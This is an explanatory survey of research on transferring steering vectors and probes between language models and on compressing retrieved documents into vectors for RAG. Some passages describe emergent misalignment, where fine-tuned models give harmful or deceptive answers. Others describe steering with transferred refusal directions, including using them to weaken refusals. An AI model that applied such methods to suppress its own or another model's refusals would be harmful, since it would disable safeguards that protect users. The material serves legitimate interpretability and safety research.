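Most of the steering experiments described so far compared a transferred vector with the target model's own vector, or with no steering at all. Neither comparison rules out that an unrelated vector of the same size would have worked as well. One 2026 study that tested this found that random directions did about as well as the transferred ones, but another from the same year found that random directions had almost no effect. The disagreement probably comes less from the models than from the steering strength and the texts used to fit the map.

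### Controls for a transferred direction

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, compared each transferred direction with three others of equal strength:

- A random direction in the target's activation space shows how much the behaviour changes under any push of that size.
- An orthogonal direction is a random direction minus its component along the target's own direction for the concept. If it works too, the effect doesn't depend on the concept's direction.
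- A mapped random direction starts as a random direction in the source and goes through the same map as the real one.

The mapped random direction matters because a ridge map's outputs lie mostly along the directions in which the target's activations vary most, and the target may react strongly to a push along any of those. A random direction drawn in the target's own space would not reveal this problem.

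The random and orthogonal controls are nearly the same test. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 0.02, so removing the random direction's component along the fixed one changes almost nothing. If a transfer passes one of these controls and fails the other, the most likely reason is chance, so it's best to test several random directions for each control.

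Armstrong and colleagues measure success by recovery, which compares the carried direction with the target's own:

recovery = (effect of carried direction − baseline) / (effect of target's own direction − baseline)

where the baseline is the behaviour without steering. This ratio is meaningless if the target's own direction barely works, because the denominator is then close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore left out target models whose own direction had too little effect.

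Sadeghi and Becker instead adjusted the strength of each direction before comparing them, so that each changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. A direction therefore could not score higher just by disrupting the model more.

### A transfer that random directions could match

Models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes start giving harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect in four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. To find each model's misalignment direction, Syed subtracted the original model's average final-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same 115 prompts. Syed measured misalignment by counting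 answers that contained code or described insecure code when the prompt hadn't asked for it. This measure misses harmful advice that contains no code.

Subtracting a model's own direction lowered the count by between 21 and 51 answers out of 115. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and orthogonal directions of the same length changed it by at most 2. Gemma was borderline because the result depended on which random direction Syed drew.

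Syed then fitted ridge maps to transfer each direction into the other three models. In six of the twelve ordered pairs, the transferred direction lowered the count by 13 to 46 answers. The largest drop, from 79 to 33, came from using Qwen's direction in Llama. In the other six pairs, the count fell by at most one. Syed counted a transfer as failing a control if the control direction had at least half the effect of the real one. All six transfers that lowered the count by 13 or more failed the random control, and five also failed the orthogonal control. Syed concluded that the mapped directions suppress the behaviour by disrupting the model in general.

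The same mapped directions were better at distinguishing the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's. Accuracy was 72–93% in eleven pairs and 23% in the twelfth, which is worse than guessing. Three of these figures, all with Gemma as the target, are very uncertain. For Llama to Gemma, for example, accuracy was 93% with a confidence interval of 8% to 97%.

### A transfer that random directions could not match

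Armstrong and colleagues used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gave 110 ordered source-target pairs. They transferred a refusal direction, a "correctness" direction that scores the possible answers to a multiple-choice question, and a sentiment probe. To test the refusal direction, they added it to the target and counted how many harmless requests the target refused. For each target, they chose from five strengths the lowest at which the target's own direction made it refuse at least half of the requests, and applied every other direction at that strength. One model rarely refused anything, so it couldn't serve as a target, which left 100 pairs.

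A ridge map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect of the target model's own refusal direction. Adding 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests to the fitting texts raised recovery to 102%, and adding only 16 of each did just as well on average. None of the controls recovered more than 1%. With the extra requests, neither model family nor model size made much difference. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% in one with 70 billion, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

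The 102% recovery applies to one strength per target. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 95% with the extra requests and 67% without them. When the directions were used to weaken refusals instead of causing them, the extra requests raised recovery from 71% to only 82%, and the random controls again had almost no effect.

The jump from 54% to 102% warrants the same caution as Huang and colleagues' first experiment, because a map fitted on harmful and harmless requests may simply reproduce the target's own refusal direction. To check how much the requests alone could achieve, Armstrong and colleagues built a refusal direction in the target from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests. This direction recovered 97%, so transferring one from the other model saved no work. They take the transfer's success as evidence that the two models handle refusal in corresponding ways.

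The 54% is a better measure of how far a map generalizes without relevant texts. When Huang and colleagues fitted their maps on a different concept, the maps recovered a similar share of the harmfulness vectors' effect, about 53% by the formula above.

The case for transferring the other two tools is stronger because building them requires labels showing which answers are correct or which reviews are positive. Without labels, the best direction Armstrong and colleagues could build from the target's activations was useless on ARC, a set of school science questions. It recovered 86% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its sentiment accuracy was 22 points below the target's own probe. The transferred tools, which used labels only in the source model, recovered 88% on ARC and 98% on TruthfulQA, and matched the target's own sentiment probe. Transfer reduces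 the labeling needed by only a little, though, because about 25 labeled ARC questions would have produced an equally good direction in the target.

Armstrong and colleagues moved all three tools with the forward map, although the previous section showed that a probe needs the transpose of the reverse map. Their method works because they translate the average activation of each class into the target's space and build a new probe there from the difference, instead of trying to reproduce the source probe's scores.

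### How the fitting texts limit a map

Armstrong and colleagues explain their results by coverage, which is how much of a direction lies in the part of activation space that the fitting texts span. Suppose the two models really are related by an affine map with matrix M, apart from random noise. As before, let S record how the source's coordinates vary together across the fitting texts, and let λ be the ridge penalty. On average over the noise, the fitted map then turns a source direction v into

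M v′, where v′ = S(S + λI)⁻¹ v

A perfect map would give Mv, but the fitted one gives Mv′. To form v′, v is split into components along the directions in which the fitting texts vary, and each component is multiplied by s / (s + λ), where s is the texts' total variation along that direction. Components along directions in which the texts vary a lot barely change, and those along directions in which the texts don't vary at all disappear.

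The coverage score is the share of the length that remains:

c = ‖v′‖ / ‖v‖

Computing it requires no labels from the target. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²), with κ = ‖M‖ ‖v‖ / ‖Mv‖

where ‖M‖ is the most that M stretches any direction. The factor κ is at least 1, and it is large when M stretches v much less than it stretches other directions.

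The small example from the earlier sections shows how coverage can fail. The true map sends (p, q) to (3 − 2q, 1 + p), so the direction (1, 1) should arrive as (−2, 1). Suppose we fit the map with a tiny penalty on only texts 1 and 2, at (0, 0) and (1, 0), which differ only in p. The fit correctly recovers that raising p by 1 raises the target's second coordinate by 1, but these texts provide no information about the effect of q. The direction (1, 1) therefore loses its second component and arrives as (0, 1), about 63 degrees from the correct direction. Coverage is 1/√2, or about 0.71. M stretches directions by at most 2, so κ is about 1.26 and the bound on sin θ is 0.89. This is also the sine of 63 degrees, so the error is as large as the bound allows.

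A transferred direction can be right even when its score is low. With all three texts and a penalty of 1/3, coverage of (1, 1) is only 0.5, but the direction arrives as (−1, 0.5), which is half the right length and points exactly the right way. Armstrong and colleagues rescale every direction before using it, so this loss of length would do no harm.

The table shows average recovery for different sets of fitting texts, with average coverage in brackets. For sentiment, it gives the carried probe's accuracy minus that of the target's own probe, in percentage points.

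| Fitting texts | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% (0.46) | −65% (0.31) | 15% (0.32) | −32.0 (0.30) |
| Ordinary questions | 54% (0.88) | 16% (0.58) | 77% (0.64) | −7.8 (0.63) |
| Ordinary questions plus a few relevant texts | 102% (0.97) | 43% (0.65) | 90% (0.77) | −4.1 (0.67) |
| Ordinary questions plus similar texts from other datasets | 88% (0.96) | 73% (0.77) | 82% (0.73) | −0.9 (0.87) |
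| Ordinary questions plus all the relevant texts | 102% (0.995) | 88% (0.83) | 98% (0.93) | +0.2 (0.90) |

The ARC results show how specific the relevant texts have to be. The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16%, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction operates on a question followed by a possible answer, but the fitting texts contained only questions.

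For a given tool, recovery almost always rises with coverage. Across more than 16,000 runs, their rank correlation was 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and the two question sets, and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, recovery averaged 99% in runs with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% in runs with coverage below 0.8.

These thresholds don't carry over between tools. Coverage of about 0.65 corresponded to 77% recovery on TruthfulQA but 43% on ARC. Coverage also doesn't predict which pairs of models will work well together. Its correlation with recovery was −0.05 among refusal pairs using the same map.

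Armstrong and colleagues found a more useful test for choosing a source. They replace an activation in the target with one mapped from the source and measure how much the target's next-word predictions change. Choosing the source that changed those predictions least raised refusal recovery under the ordinary-question map from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

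### Fitting on one subject and testing on another

An earlier paper from the same group reported that maps between models fail when they are fitted on one kind of text and tested on another. To find out why, Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on each of nine subjects and measured R², the share of variance in the target model's activations that the map explains. Always guessing the test subject's average activation would score 0, and a negative score means the map does worse than that guess.

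| Map fitted on | Tested on | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | New prompts from the same subject | 0.48 |
| One subject | The other eight subjects | −1.94 |
| Eight subjects | The ninth | −0.62 |
| All nine subjects | New prompts from all nine | 0.47 |

Single-subject maps scored below zero in 90% of the cross-subject tests. But one map fitted on all nine subjects did about as well as nine separate ones, so the subjects don't need different maps. The single-subject maps failed because they were applied outside the data they were fitted on. A nonlinear map improved R² by only about 0.05, which supports the assumption that the relation between two models is close to linear in the region the fitting texts cover.

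A map with a negative R² may still carry directions well. If it misplaces every maths problem by the same amount in the same direction, R² falls sharply, but a steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the shared error would cancel. Sadeghi and Becker's maps had an R² of 0.48–0.70 on neutral text and only 0.13–0.47 on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, but the carried probes still performed well.

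### Why might the two studies disagree?

Neither study repeated the other's experiment, so we can only infer an explanation from their methods. The most likely one is the length of the vectors. In Syed's tests on Llama, random vectors as long as Llama's own vector had almost no effect, but random vectors as long as the one transferred from Qwen removed code from at least 23 answers. The model, layer and prompts were the same, so the transferred vector probably changed Llama's activations much more than its own vector did. The same contrast appears in Qwen and Ministral.

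Vector length could also explain a pattern that Syed attributes to how different model families organize their representations. Gemma's direction worked in all three other models, Qwen's in two, Ministral's in one and Llama's in none. The models rank in the same order by how far fine-tuning shifted their activations, with effect sizes of 614, 96, 24 and 19 on Syed's measure. Larger shifts may have produced longer vectors. Armstrong and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling every direction to the same length and using the lowest strength that works for the target model's own direction.

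Where the vector is added may also matter. Syed describes adding it at the last token of the prompt, after the final layer. No attention follows that point, so the vector can directly change only the first token of the answer and affects the rest only through that token. Adding any of many different vectors could change a first token that would have led to code. Armstrong and colleagues added theirs at every position and, in most models, halfway through the layers, where the later layers still had to process it.

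Syed's maps probably had poor coverage too. Syed fitted them on 115 prompts, with a penalty fixed in advance. Those prompts span at most 114 dimensions of spaces that have well over a thousand. Syed describes the fitting data as "aligned activations". If that means activations from the models before fine-tuning, the data contained no examples of the shift that the maps then had to transfer.

Two other differences, model size and the type of test, explain less than one might expect. Syed's models were small, but the two smallest targets in the other study recovered 97% and 102%. Syed also tested whether steering could stop a behaviour, which seems easier to do by accident than starting one. However, random directions also had almost no effect when Armstrong and colleagues tested directions for weakening refusals. This is some evidence against the suspicion, raised by Sudakov and colleagues'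 results, that almost any vector disrupts refusal, although Sudakov and colleagues tuned the strength for each pair and Armstrong and colleagues didn't.

A direct test would repeat Syed's experiment in the middle layers, rescale all vectors to the length of the target's own vector, and include some fine-tuned activations in the fitting data. If random directions still matched the transferred one, misalignment would be a real exception to what Armstrong and colleagues found for refusal.

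### Do probes transfer better than steering vectors?

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps only on neutral text, so their results are best compared with those from the map that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on ordinary questions. The figures are similar. The refusal direction's 54% is within the 44–93% that Sadeghi and Becker found for steering vectors. The transferred sentiment probe scored 81.7% and the target's own probe scored 89.5%, so the transferred probe kept about 80% of the above-chance accuracy, close to the 81–91% that Sadeghi and Becker found for probes.

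In 11 of Sadeghi and Becker's 12 combinations of concept and ordered model pair, the probe kept a larger share than the steering vector did. They also tried a third concept, "unknown", which separates questions a model can't answer from those it can. Transferred probes kept 89–96% for this concept. On questions where the model was unsure, transferred steering vectors produced 30–79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the target's own vector produced.

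The gap is partly an effect of the scale. The targets' own probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on a measure that can't exceed 1, and near that ceiling a sizable loss of separation between two classes lowers the score by only a few hundredths. Sadeghi and Becker recalculated the results on a scale without a ceiling, where the transferred probes kept 65–79%. That was still more than the steering vectors kept in 9 of the 12 combinations, but 9 of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. Probes probably transfer somewhat more reliably than steering vectors, but the evidence comes from only three models, and better coverage might close the gap.

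Their experiment on "unknown" also shows why controls are needed even within a single model. When side effects were matched, steering towards "unknown" raised the share of "I don't know" answers on uncertain questions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction. With stronger steering, the random direction also changed many more uncertain answers than confident ones. A researcher who looked only at that selectivity might have concluded that the random direction represented ignorance.

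### Results that depend on the strength chosen

In another 2026 study, Agarwal tested steering vectors on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Armstrong and colleagues report that Agarwal found transfer works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size, but their own tests on small models didn't confirm this. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, gives the overall figures. At the best strength for each pair, steering had the intended effect 71.0% of the time with vectors carried over from another model and 68.0% with the model's own, against a baseline of 65.7%. The advantage of the carried vectors wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.14).

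If the baseline means no steering, the models' own vectors added only 2.3 points, which leaves little for a transferred vector to recover. The formula gives a recovery of 230%, but this is not evidence of excellent transfer. Choosing the best strength separately for each pair also favors the transferred vectors, because some strength will look good by chance.

Pinto's own work tests whether vectors that steer a model in ordinary chat also work when the same model uses tools as an agent. The usual measure of transfer is the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some steering strengths and below 1 at others. In Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Recovery between models is the same kind of ratio, so it could depend just as much on the strength at which it is measured. Armstrong and colleagues' result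 over the full range of strengths is therefore more reassuring than their 102% recovery figure.

The choice of which layers to pair can matter as much as the steering strength. Sudakov and colleagues fixed the strength in advance and found that a transferred vector could work almost fully or hardly at all, depending on how they had matched the two models' layers.

### Emotions in vision-language models

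In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a test that makes general disruption easy to spot. They used photographs of faces to build vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that answer questions about pictures. They then added one vector at a time while the model processed a new face, and measured how the probabilities of all six emotion words changed. A vector that merely disrupts the model should not consistently raise the probability of the right word and lower those of the other five.

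Qwen3-VL's own vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered the others by 1.43. Random and orthogonal vectors changed almost nothing. In another test, steering changed the emotion the model reported for 47% of faces, but the gender for only 2%.

When Xing and colleagues copied emotion vectors from a second model, Ministral-3, into Qwen3-VL unchanged, the vectors had no selective effect. The researchers then fitted a rotation on 3,000 images that both models had processed, without using the vectors or any emotion labels.

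| Vector added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with Qwen3-VL's own vector | Rise in log-probability of the matching emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3's, copied unchanged | about 0 | about 0 |
| Ministral-3's, rotation fitted on everyday photographs | 0.47 | 3.33 |
| Ministral-3's, rotation fitted on neutral faces | 0.70 | 4.11 |
| Qwen3-VL's own | 1 | 4.96 |

The rotated vectors also lowered the competing emotions. The rotation fitted on neutral faces recovered 83% of the effect, compared with 67% for the one fitted on everyday photographs. This fits the idea of coverage, since neutral faces are closer to emotional faces than everyday photographs are. But the coverage formula doesn't apply to rotations, because they preserve length. A component that the fitting images don't cover keeps its full length and may point in the wrong direction.

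Cosine similarity was a poor guide to a vector's effect. Within each model, vectors built from stories about an emotion had a cosine of only 0.15–0.31 with vectors built from faces, yet they steered the model's reading of faces about as well as the face vectors did. The two kinds of vector may share a small component that produces most of the steering effect.

### How specific is the content that transfers?

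A direction can pass all of these controls and still carry only part of the concept. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* transferred vectors between language models and image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes without processing any text. Vectors transferred with a rotation fitted on the names of other classes raised the intended class's score in all 437 model pairs, while a rotation fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. But the transferred vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and they mostly conveyed the broad category. About two-thirds of the rise in score was shared with closely related classes, and the intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

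The target's own direction may also be less specific than its name suggests, and a transfer that reproduces it perfectly will have the same fault. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests steering that seems to repair a model's reasoning on rules the model already applied correctly, and finds that the steering often just makes one answer more likely regardless of the question. Suppose a model wrongly rejects some valid arguments. A vector that pushes it towards answering "valid" will correct those errors, but it will also make the model accept invalid arguments that it used to reject. The vector could then be transferred to another model with a recovery of 100%, and beat every random direction, without improving either model's reasoning.

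## How can a retrieved document be given to a model as a few vectors, and what is lost?

A steering vector carries a single concept, but answering many questions requires a specific fact that the language model never learned. The usual way to supply the fact is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the question's and pastes their text into the model's prompt.

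Pasting retrieved passages into a prompt makes it much longer. *xRAG* (2024), which introduced replacing a whole passage with one vector, used 37 million Wikipedia passages averaging 180 tokens each. Five such passages add 900 tokens to a question of perhaps 20, but only five tokens if each passage becomes one soft token.

### What the shorter prompt saves

A language model does about the same amount of feed-forward computation for every token in its prompt, and attention computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. Replacing 900 tokens with five removes nearly all of this computation and shrinks the KV cache. Generating the answer still takes almost as long, because the model produces one token at a time. With one passage per question, xRAG cut computation by a factor of 3.5 but running time by a factor of only 1.6.

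Compression saves more time and memory as the number of documents grows. *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (Guo, Zhang and Ren, 2026) replaced every 16 tokens with one vector. With five documents, this cut the time until the first word of the answer from 373 to 84 milliseconds and peak memory by 12%. With thirty documents, it cut the time from 4,782 to 201 milliseconds and peak memory by 75%.

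These figures assume someone has already computed and stored the vectors. *REFRAG* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) produced the first word 16.5 times sooner with stored vectors, but only 8.6 times sooner when it had to compute them on the spot. Stored vectors also take up more disk space than the text they replace. A 180-token passage is less than a kilobyte of plain text, while a single vector of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, is about eight kilobytes.

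### One vector per passage

The search already requires an embedding of each passage, and *xRAG* uses that same embedding, E, a second time. A projector W, which is a network with two layers, converts E into a soft token. The language model then receives

W(E), e₁, e₂, …, eₙ

where e₁ to eₙ are the ordinary embeddings of the question's tokens. The retrieval model and the language model stay frozen, and only the projector learns. It has less than 0.5% as many weights as Mistral 7B, the smaller of the two language models in the experiments.

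Training has two stages:

1. In paraphrase pretraining, the prompt contains the soft token and an instruction such as "The above text could be paraphrased as:". Training adjusts the projector so that the language model gives a higher probability to the passage's actual words. This stage uses two million passages.
2. In instruction tuning, the prompt contains the soft token and a task, such as answering a question or summarizing the passage. This stage uses about 955,000 examples.

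The second stage minimizes

−log P(answer | W(E), question) + 2 · KL(P_text ‖ P_vector)

Here P_text is the language model's word probabilities when it processes the full passage, P_vector is its probabilities when it gets the soft token instead, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart they are. The first term rewards correct answers. The second, known as self-distillation, rewards responding to the soft token as the model would to the text. On four question-answering benchmarks, leaving out self-distillation lowered the average score from 44.6% to 41.5%. Leaving out either whole stage lowered it to 38–39%, not much above the 37% that Mistral scored with no documents.

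The table shows the results for Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, with one retrieved passage per question.

| Benchmark | Mistral, no passage | Mistral, one vector | Mistral, full text | Mixtral, no passage | Mixtral, one vector | Mixtral, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.3 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| TriviaQA | 57.1 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 71.1 | 74.1 | 70.3 |
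| Web Questions | 34.9 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 41.3 |
| HotpotQA | 27.0 | 34.1 | 38.8 | 32.9 | 39.7 | 43.5 |
| FactKG | 54.8 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 62.6 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Average, including TruthfulQA | 36.5 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 46.9 | 46.2 |

For Mistral, the vector gives 84% of the average improvement that the full text gives, but only about 60% on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining several facts, and 64% on FactKG, which asks whether a claim is true. Reducing each passage to one distinctive word raised the average only from 36.5 to 37.5, so the vector evidently conveys much more than a keyword.

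### The projector as a stitching layer

xRAG is a stitched network. The source is the retrieval model, cut after its last layer, the target is the language model, entered before its first, and the projector is the stitching layer. Unlike most stitches it isn't affine, and it handles one vector for a whole passage instead of one per token.

The projector must be trained by task-loss matching, because direct matching needs a target vector and a language model has no input vector of its own that represents a whole passage. Self-distillation is the closest substitute, but it matches the model's outputs, not its activations. As with other task-trained stitches, a soft token may therefore produce the right answers while being unlike anything the language model normally processes.

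Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report a possible symptom of this in *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They trained an encoder to compress documents so that a frozen language model could reproduce them. Then they told the language model to ignore the document and output a particular string of random letters. It did so when the document was supplied as text, but when it received the compressed vectors instead, it recited the document, and nearly all its attention went to the vectors. Liu and colleagues argue that training for reconstruction gives the vectors extremely large magnitudes, which leaves the other tokens with little influence. The demonstration uses a single document, but they also report that a model trained to answer questions from such vectors sometimes ignored the question.

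### Training a model to write soft tokens

A retrieval embedding only has to place a passage near the questions it answers, so it can leave out details that don't help the search. A second design avoids this by training a language model to compress each document into several soft tokens.

DEX-Comp, built by Guo and colleagues, uses a copy of Mistral 7B as its compressor. The compressor receives the document followed by one special token for every 16 document tokens, rounded down, so a 180-token passage gets 11. Attention lets each special token gather information from the whole passage, and its activation at the last layer becomes a soft token. A second copy of Mistral uses the soft tokens to answer the question. Each copy has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. When an answer is wrong, training can correct both how the compressor encodes the passage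 and how the second copy uses the soft tokens.

Guo and colleagues first had an unmodified Mistral answer the training questions from the full text. They used the questions it got right for distillation, as in xRAG. For the questions it got wrong, they used reinforcement learning, because imitation would teach Mistral's mistakes. In this stage, DEX-Comp produces several answers from the compressed documents. Each answer scores 1 if it contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. With five retrieved documents, a judging model rated 72.5% of DEX-Comp's answers correct, averaged over five benchmarks. On the same test, xRAG, which was designed for a single passage, scored 49.0%.

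REFRAG combines features of both designs. A small encoder turns each chunk of 8, 16 or 32 tokens into one vector, and a projector passes it to LLaMA-2-7B. Training everything at once failed, so Lin and colleagues first had the frozen LLaMA reconstruct a single chunk, gradually added more, and only then trained LLaMA itself. Performance fell noticeably with 64 tokens per vector.

REFRAG can also leave some chunks as text, and is trained by reinforcement learning to choose which ones. If each vector replaces 16 tokens but one chunk in 15 stays uncompressed, the overall compression is 8-fold. This mixture predicted the text that followed better than compressing every chunk 8-fold did, which suggests that a few passages contain details worth keeping word for word.

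### Phones, questions and code

Memory and disk space are scarce on a phone. Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore use the same stored vectors for searching and for answering. A single language model with 135 million or 1 billion parameters encodes each passage of about 100 words as 32 or 16 vectors. To score a passage, the system compares each of the question's vectors with the passage's vectors, keeps the best match score for each, and averages those scores. A small network then converts the highest-scoring passage's vectors into soft tokens.

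Using one set of vectors for both search and answering takes about 0.74 gigabytes for 10,000 passages, half as much as keeping separate sets. Training a shared set is sensitive to how the two goals are balanced. When Killingback and colleagues removed the learned scaling that balances them, the smaller model's score on Natural Questions fell from 34% to 17%.

These systems all compress a document without using the question, so the vectors can be stored and reused. In SeleCom, by Liu and colleagues, a small model instead processes the question and the document together and passes on only two vectors, an 82-fold compression on average. Liu and colleagues trained the small model on 14 million synthetic questions of increasing difficulty, then taught the answering model to use the vectors. The small model has to process every retrieved document again for each new question, but with five documents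 an answer still took about 0.6 seconds instead of 1.5. Because the small model sees the question, it could in principle work out the answer and pass on only that, so SeleCom's scores are weaker evidence of how much of a document two vectors can hold.

*Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh, 2026) applies the idea to programming, where completing a line often depends on functions defined in other files. The system embeds each chunk of up to 512 tokens, then merges up to eight vectors at a time into vectors for files, folders and the whole project. For each completion, it retrieves 32 vectors from any level of this tree and converts each into a soft token. On RepoBench, a test of next-line prediction, it got 61.3% of lines exactly right and took 0.7 seconds per line. Three systems that retrieve code as text scored 60.3–65.9% but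 took 9 to 18 seconds. The systems use different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

### How can a compressed document beat its own text?

In several of these experiments, a model did better with the compressed document than with the original. Compression can't add facts to a document, so the most obvious explanation is that the compressed system has usually been trained on the task, while the model it is compared with often hasn't. The table separates comparisons with a model that was trained on the task from comparisons with one that wasn't. The benchmarks and scoring methods differ, so only scores within a row are comparable.

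| System | Tokens per vector | Benchmark | Compressed | Full text, untrained model | Full text, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xRAG*, Mistral | 175 | Average of six tasks | 42.5 | 43.6 | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 8 | Natural Questions (8 passages compressed, 1 as text) | 23.0 | – | 24.0 |
| Killingback and colleagues, larger model | 14 | Natural Questions | 36.1 | – | 36.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral | 82 | Natural Questions | 50.9 | 41.0 | 50.9 |
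| Guo and colleagues | 16 | Average of five benchmarks | 72.5 | 70.5 | 76.8 |

The last row is the best test. DEX-Comp beats an untrained Mistral that has the full text, but when Guo and colleagues gave the full-text model the same reinforcement learning, it scored 76.8%. Compression therefore lowered the score by about 4 points on average, and by more than 7 on HotpotQA. But training with compression took 13 GPU-hours instead of 38. With thirty documents, full-text training didn't fit in memory, so a compressed system may be the best that some developers can train.

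Some of what training teaches is how to phrase an answer. Liu and colleagues found that Mistral without fine-tuning, given the full text, matched the reference answer exactly on 8% of Natural Questions. After fine-tuning it matched 41%, about the same as SeleCom's 42%. A judging model that accepted differently worded answers rated Mistral 41% correct before fine-tuning and 51% after, so much of the apparent fivefold improvement came from wording.

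Something similar may explain xRAG's lead on Web Questions, where the model scored 39.4 with the vector and 37.8 with the text. A Mistral model fine-tuned directly on xRAG's training data scored 40.5. xRAG leaves the language model frozen, but a soft token could still steer it towards the benchmark's short-answer format.

The xRAG paper offers another explanation, that retrieved text is sometimes irrelevant and misleads the model. By its figures, Mistral answered about 37 out of 100 questions correctly with no passage. With the full text, it still got about 28 of those right and corrected about 18 others. With the vector, it kept about 31 and corrected about 14. The vector caused fewer errors than the text but also corrected fewer, which could mean that compression filters out misleading details, or just that the vector influences the model less.

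Sorokin and colleagues looked only at cases where a scoring model predicted that the retrieved code would do harm. On their measure of code quality, the model scored 18.1 with no retrieved code, 14.4 with the code as text, and 16.7 with their compressed system. Compression reduced the damage, but using no retrieved code was better.

A compressed system may also have better evidence. REFRAG can fit eight compressed passages in the prompt length the text model uses for one. This raised its average over 16 tasks by 1.2 points, but not its score on Natural Questions. When both had the same ten passages, they performed about equally. Part of the score of Killingback and colleagues' smaller model comes from better search. It got 34.3% on Natural Questions with its own search results, but 29.7% with those of ColBERT, a standard search model. A text-based model using ColBERT got 32.8%.

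SeleCom's result on HotpotQA with five documents is a partial exception, at 76.6% against 70.0% for the fine-tuned full-text model. But SeleCom's small model had also trained on the 14 million synthetic questions, which the full-text model had not, and the full-text model scored higher on four of the other five benchmarks. Together, these experiments give little reason to think that a compressed document is better than its text when the models have equal training and the same documents.

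### Names, numbers and several facts at once

Average scores can hide lost information, because many benchmark questions need only the gist of a passage or ask for facts the model already knows. In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) tested xRAG with Mistral on longer and harder material, compressing everything the model would normally have in its prompt into one vector.

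| Task | Nothing supplied | One vector | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all documents | 27.6% | 29.7% | 66.4% |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 27.6% | 37.4% | 77.2% |
| TriviaQA | 59.0% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| School maths, with worked examples | 44.0% | 33.6% | 47.7% |

For HotpotQA, the vector replaced about 1,500 words and gave only 5% of the benefit of the text. When it replaced just the relevant paragraphs, about 300 words, it gave 20%. In mathematics, the model did worse with compressed examples than with no examples.

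To test what the vectors contained, Łajewska and colleagues asked Mistral to reconstruct the original text from them, using passages of one, five or ten sentences. The reconstructions included only 28% of the names, dates, numbers and similar items in the originals. Numbers were the hardest to recover. A version of xRAG that they retrained from the published code recovered 23% of them. The reconstructions mostly kept the topic but got the details wrong. These figures may understate what the vectors hold, because Mistral might be able to use some details that it can't write out on request.

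The model fills in the missing details, so its answers show no gaps. Łajewska and colleagues had another model rate how well the source supported each claim in the output. For summaries of scientific papers, the rating fell from 0.97 with the full text to 0.39 with one vector. A standard measure of similarity to the reference summary barely reflected this drop, falling only from 0.83 to 0.80.

*LatentPress* (2026) found a similar problem in another compression system. As compression increased, the model more often repeated itself, gave no answer, or declined questions it could answer from the full text. Those failures are easy to notice. The model also gave short answers in the right style but with the wrong fact, which the paper attributes to information that was truly lost.

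Badly formatted answers can also look like lost information. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, REFRAG scored 3% with eight compressed passages, while the full-text model scored 29% with one passage. Guessing should get about half the questions right, so both models probably gave many answers in a form that the strict scoring rejected.

Names in code must be exact. Sorokin and colleagues found that many of their system's errors were invented identifiers, because the model could not reconstruct rare function names from the vectors. Adding up to 64 tokens of actual names as text raised their code-quality score from 38.4 to 42.8. REFRAG's uncompressed chunks may help for the same reason.

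Giving a model more vectors doesn't automatically help. When Łajewska and colleagues gave xRAG one vector per sentence, its score fell from 37% to 26% on HotpotQA's relevant paragraphs and from 69% to 22% on TriviaQA. xRAG had learned to use one vector at a time and couldn't combine several. After further training with one vector per sentence, its score on the relevant paragraphs rose to 46%, and the share of numbers it recovered rose from 9% to 50%. But it still scored only 15% when given all of HotpotQA's documents.

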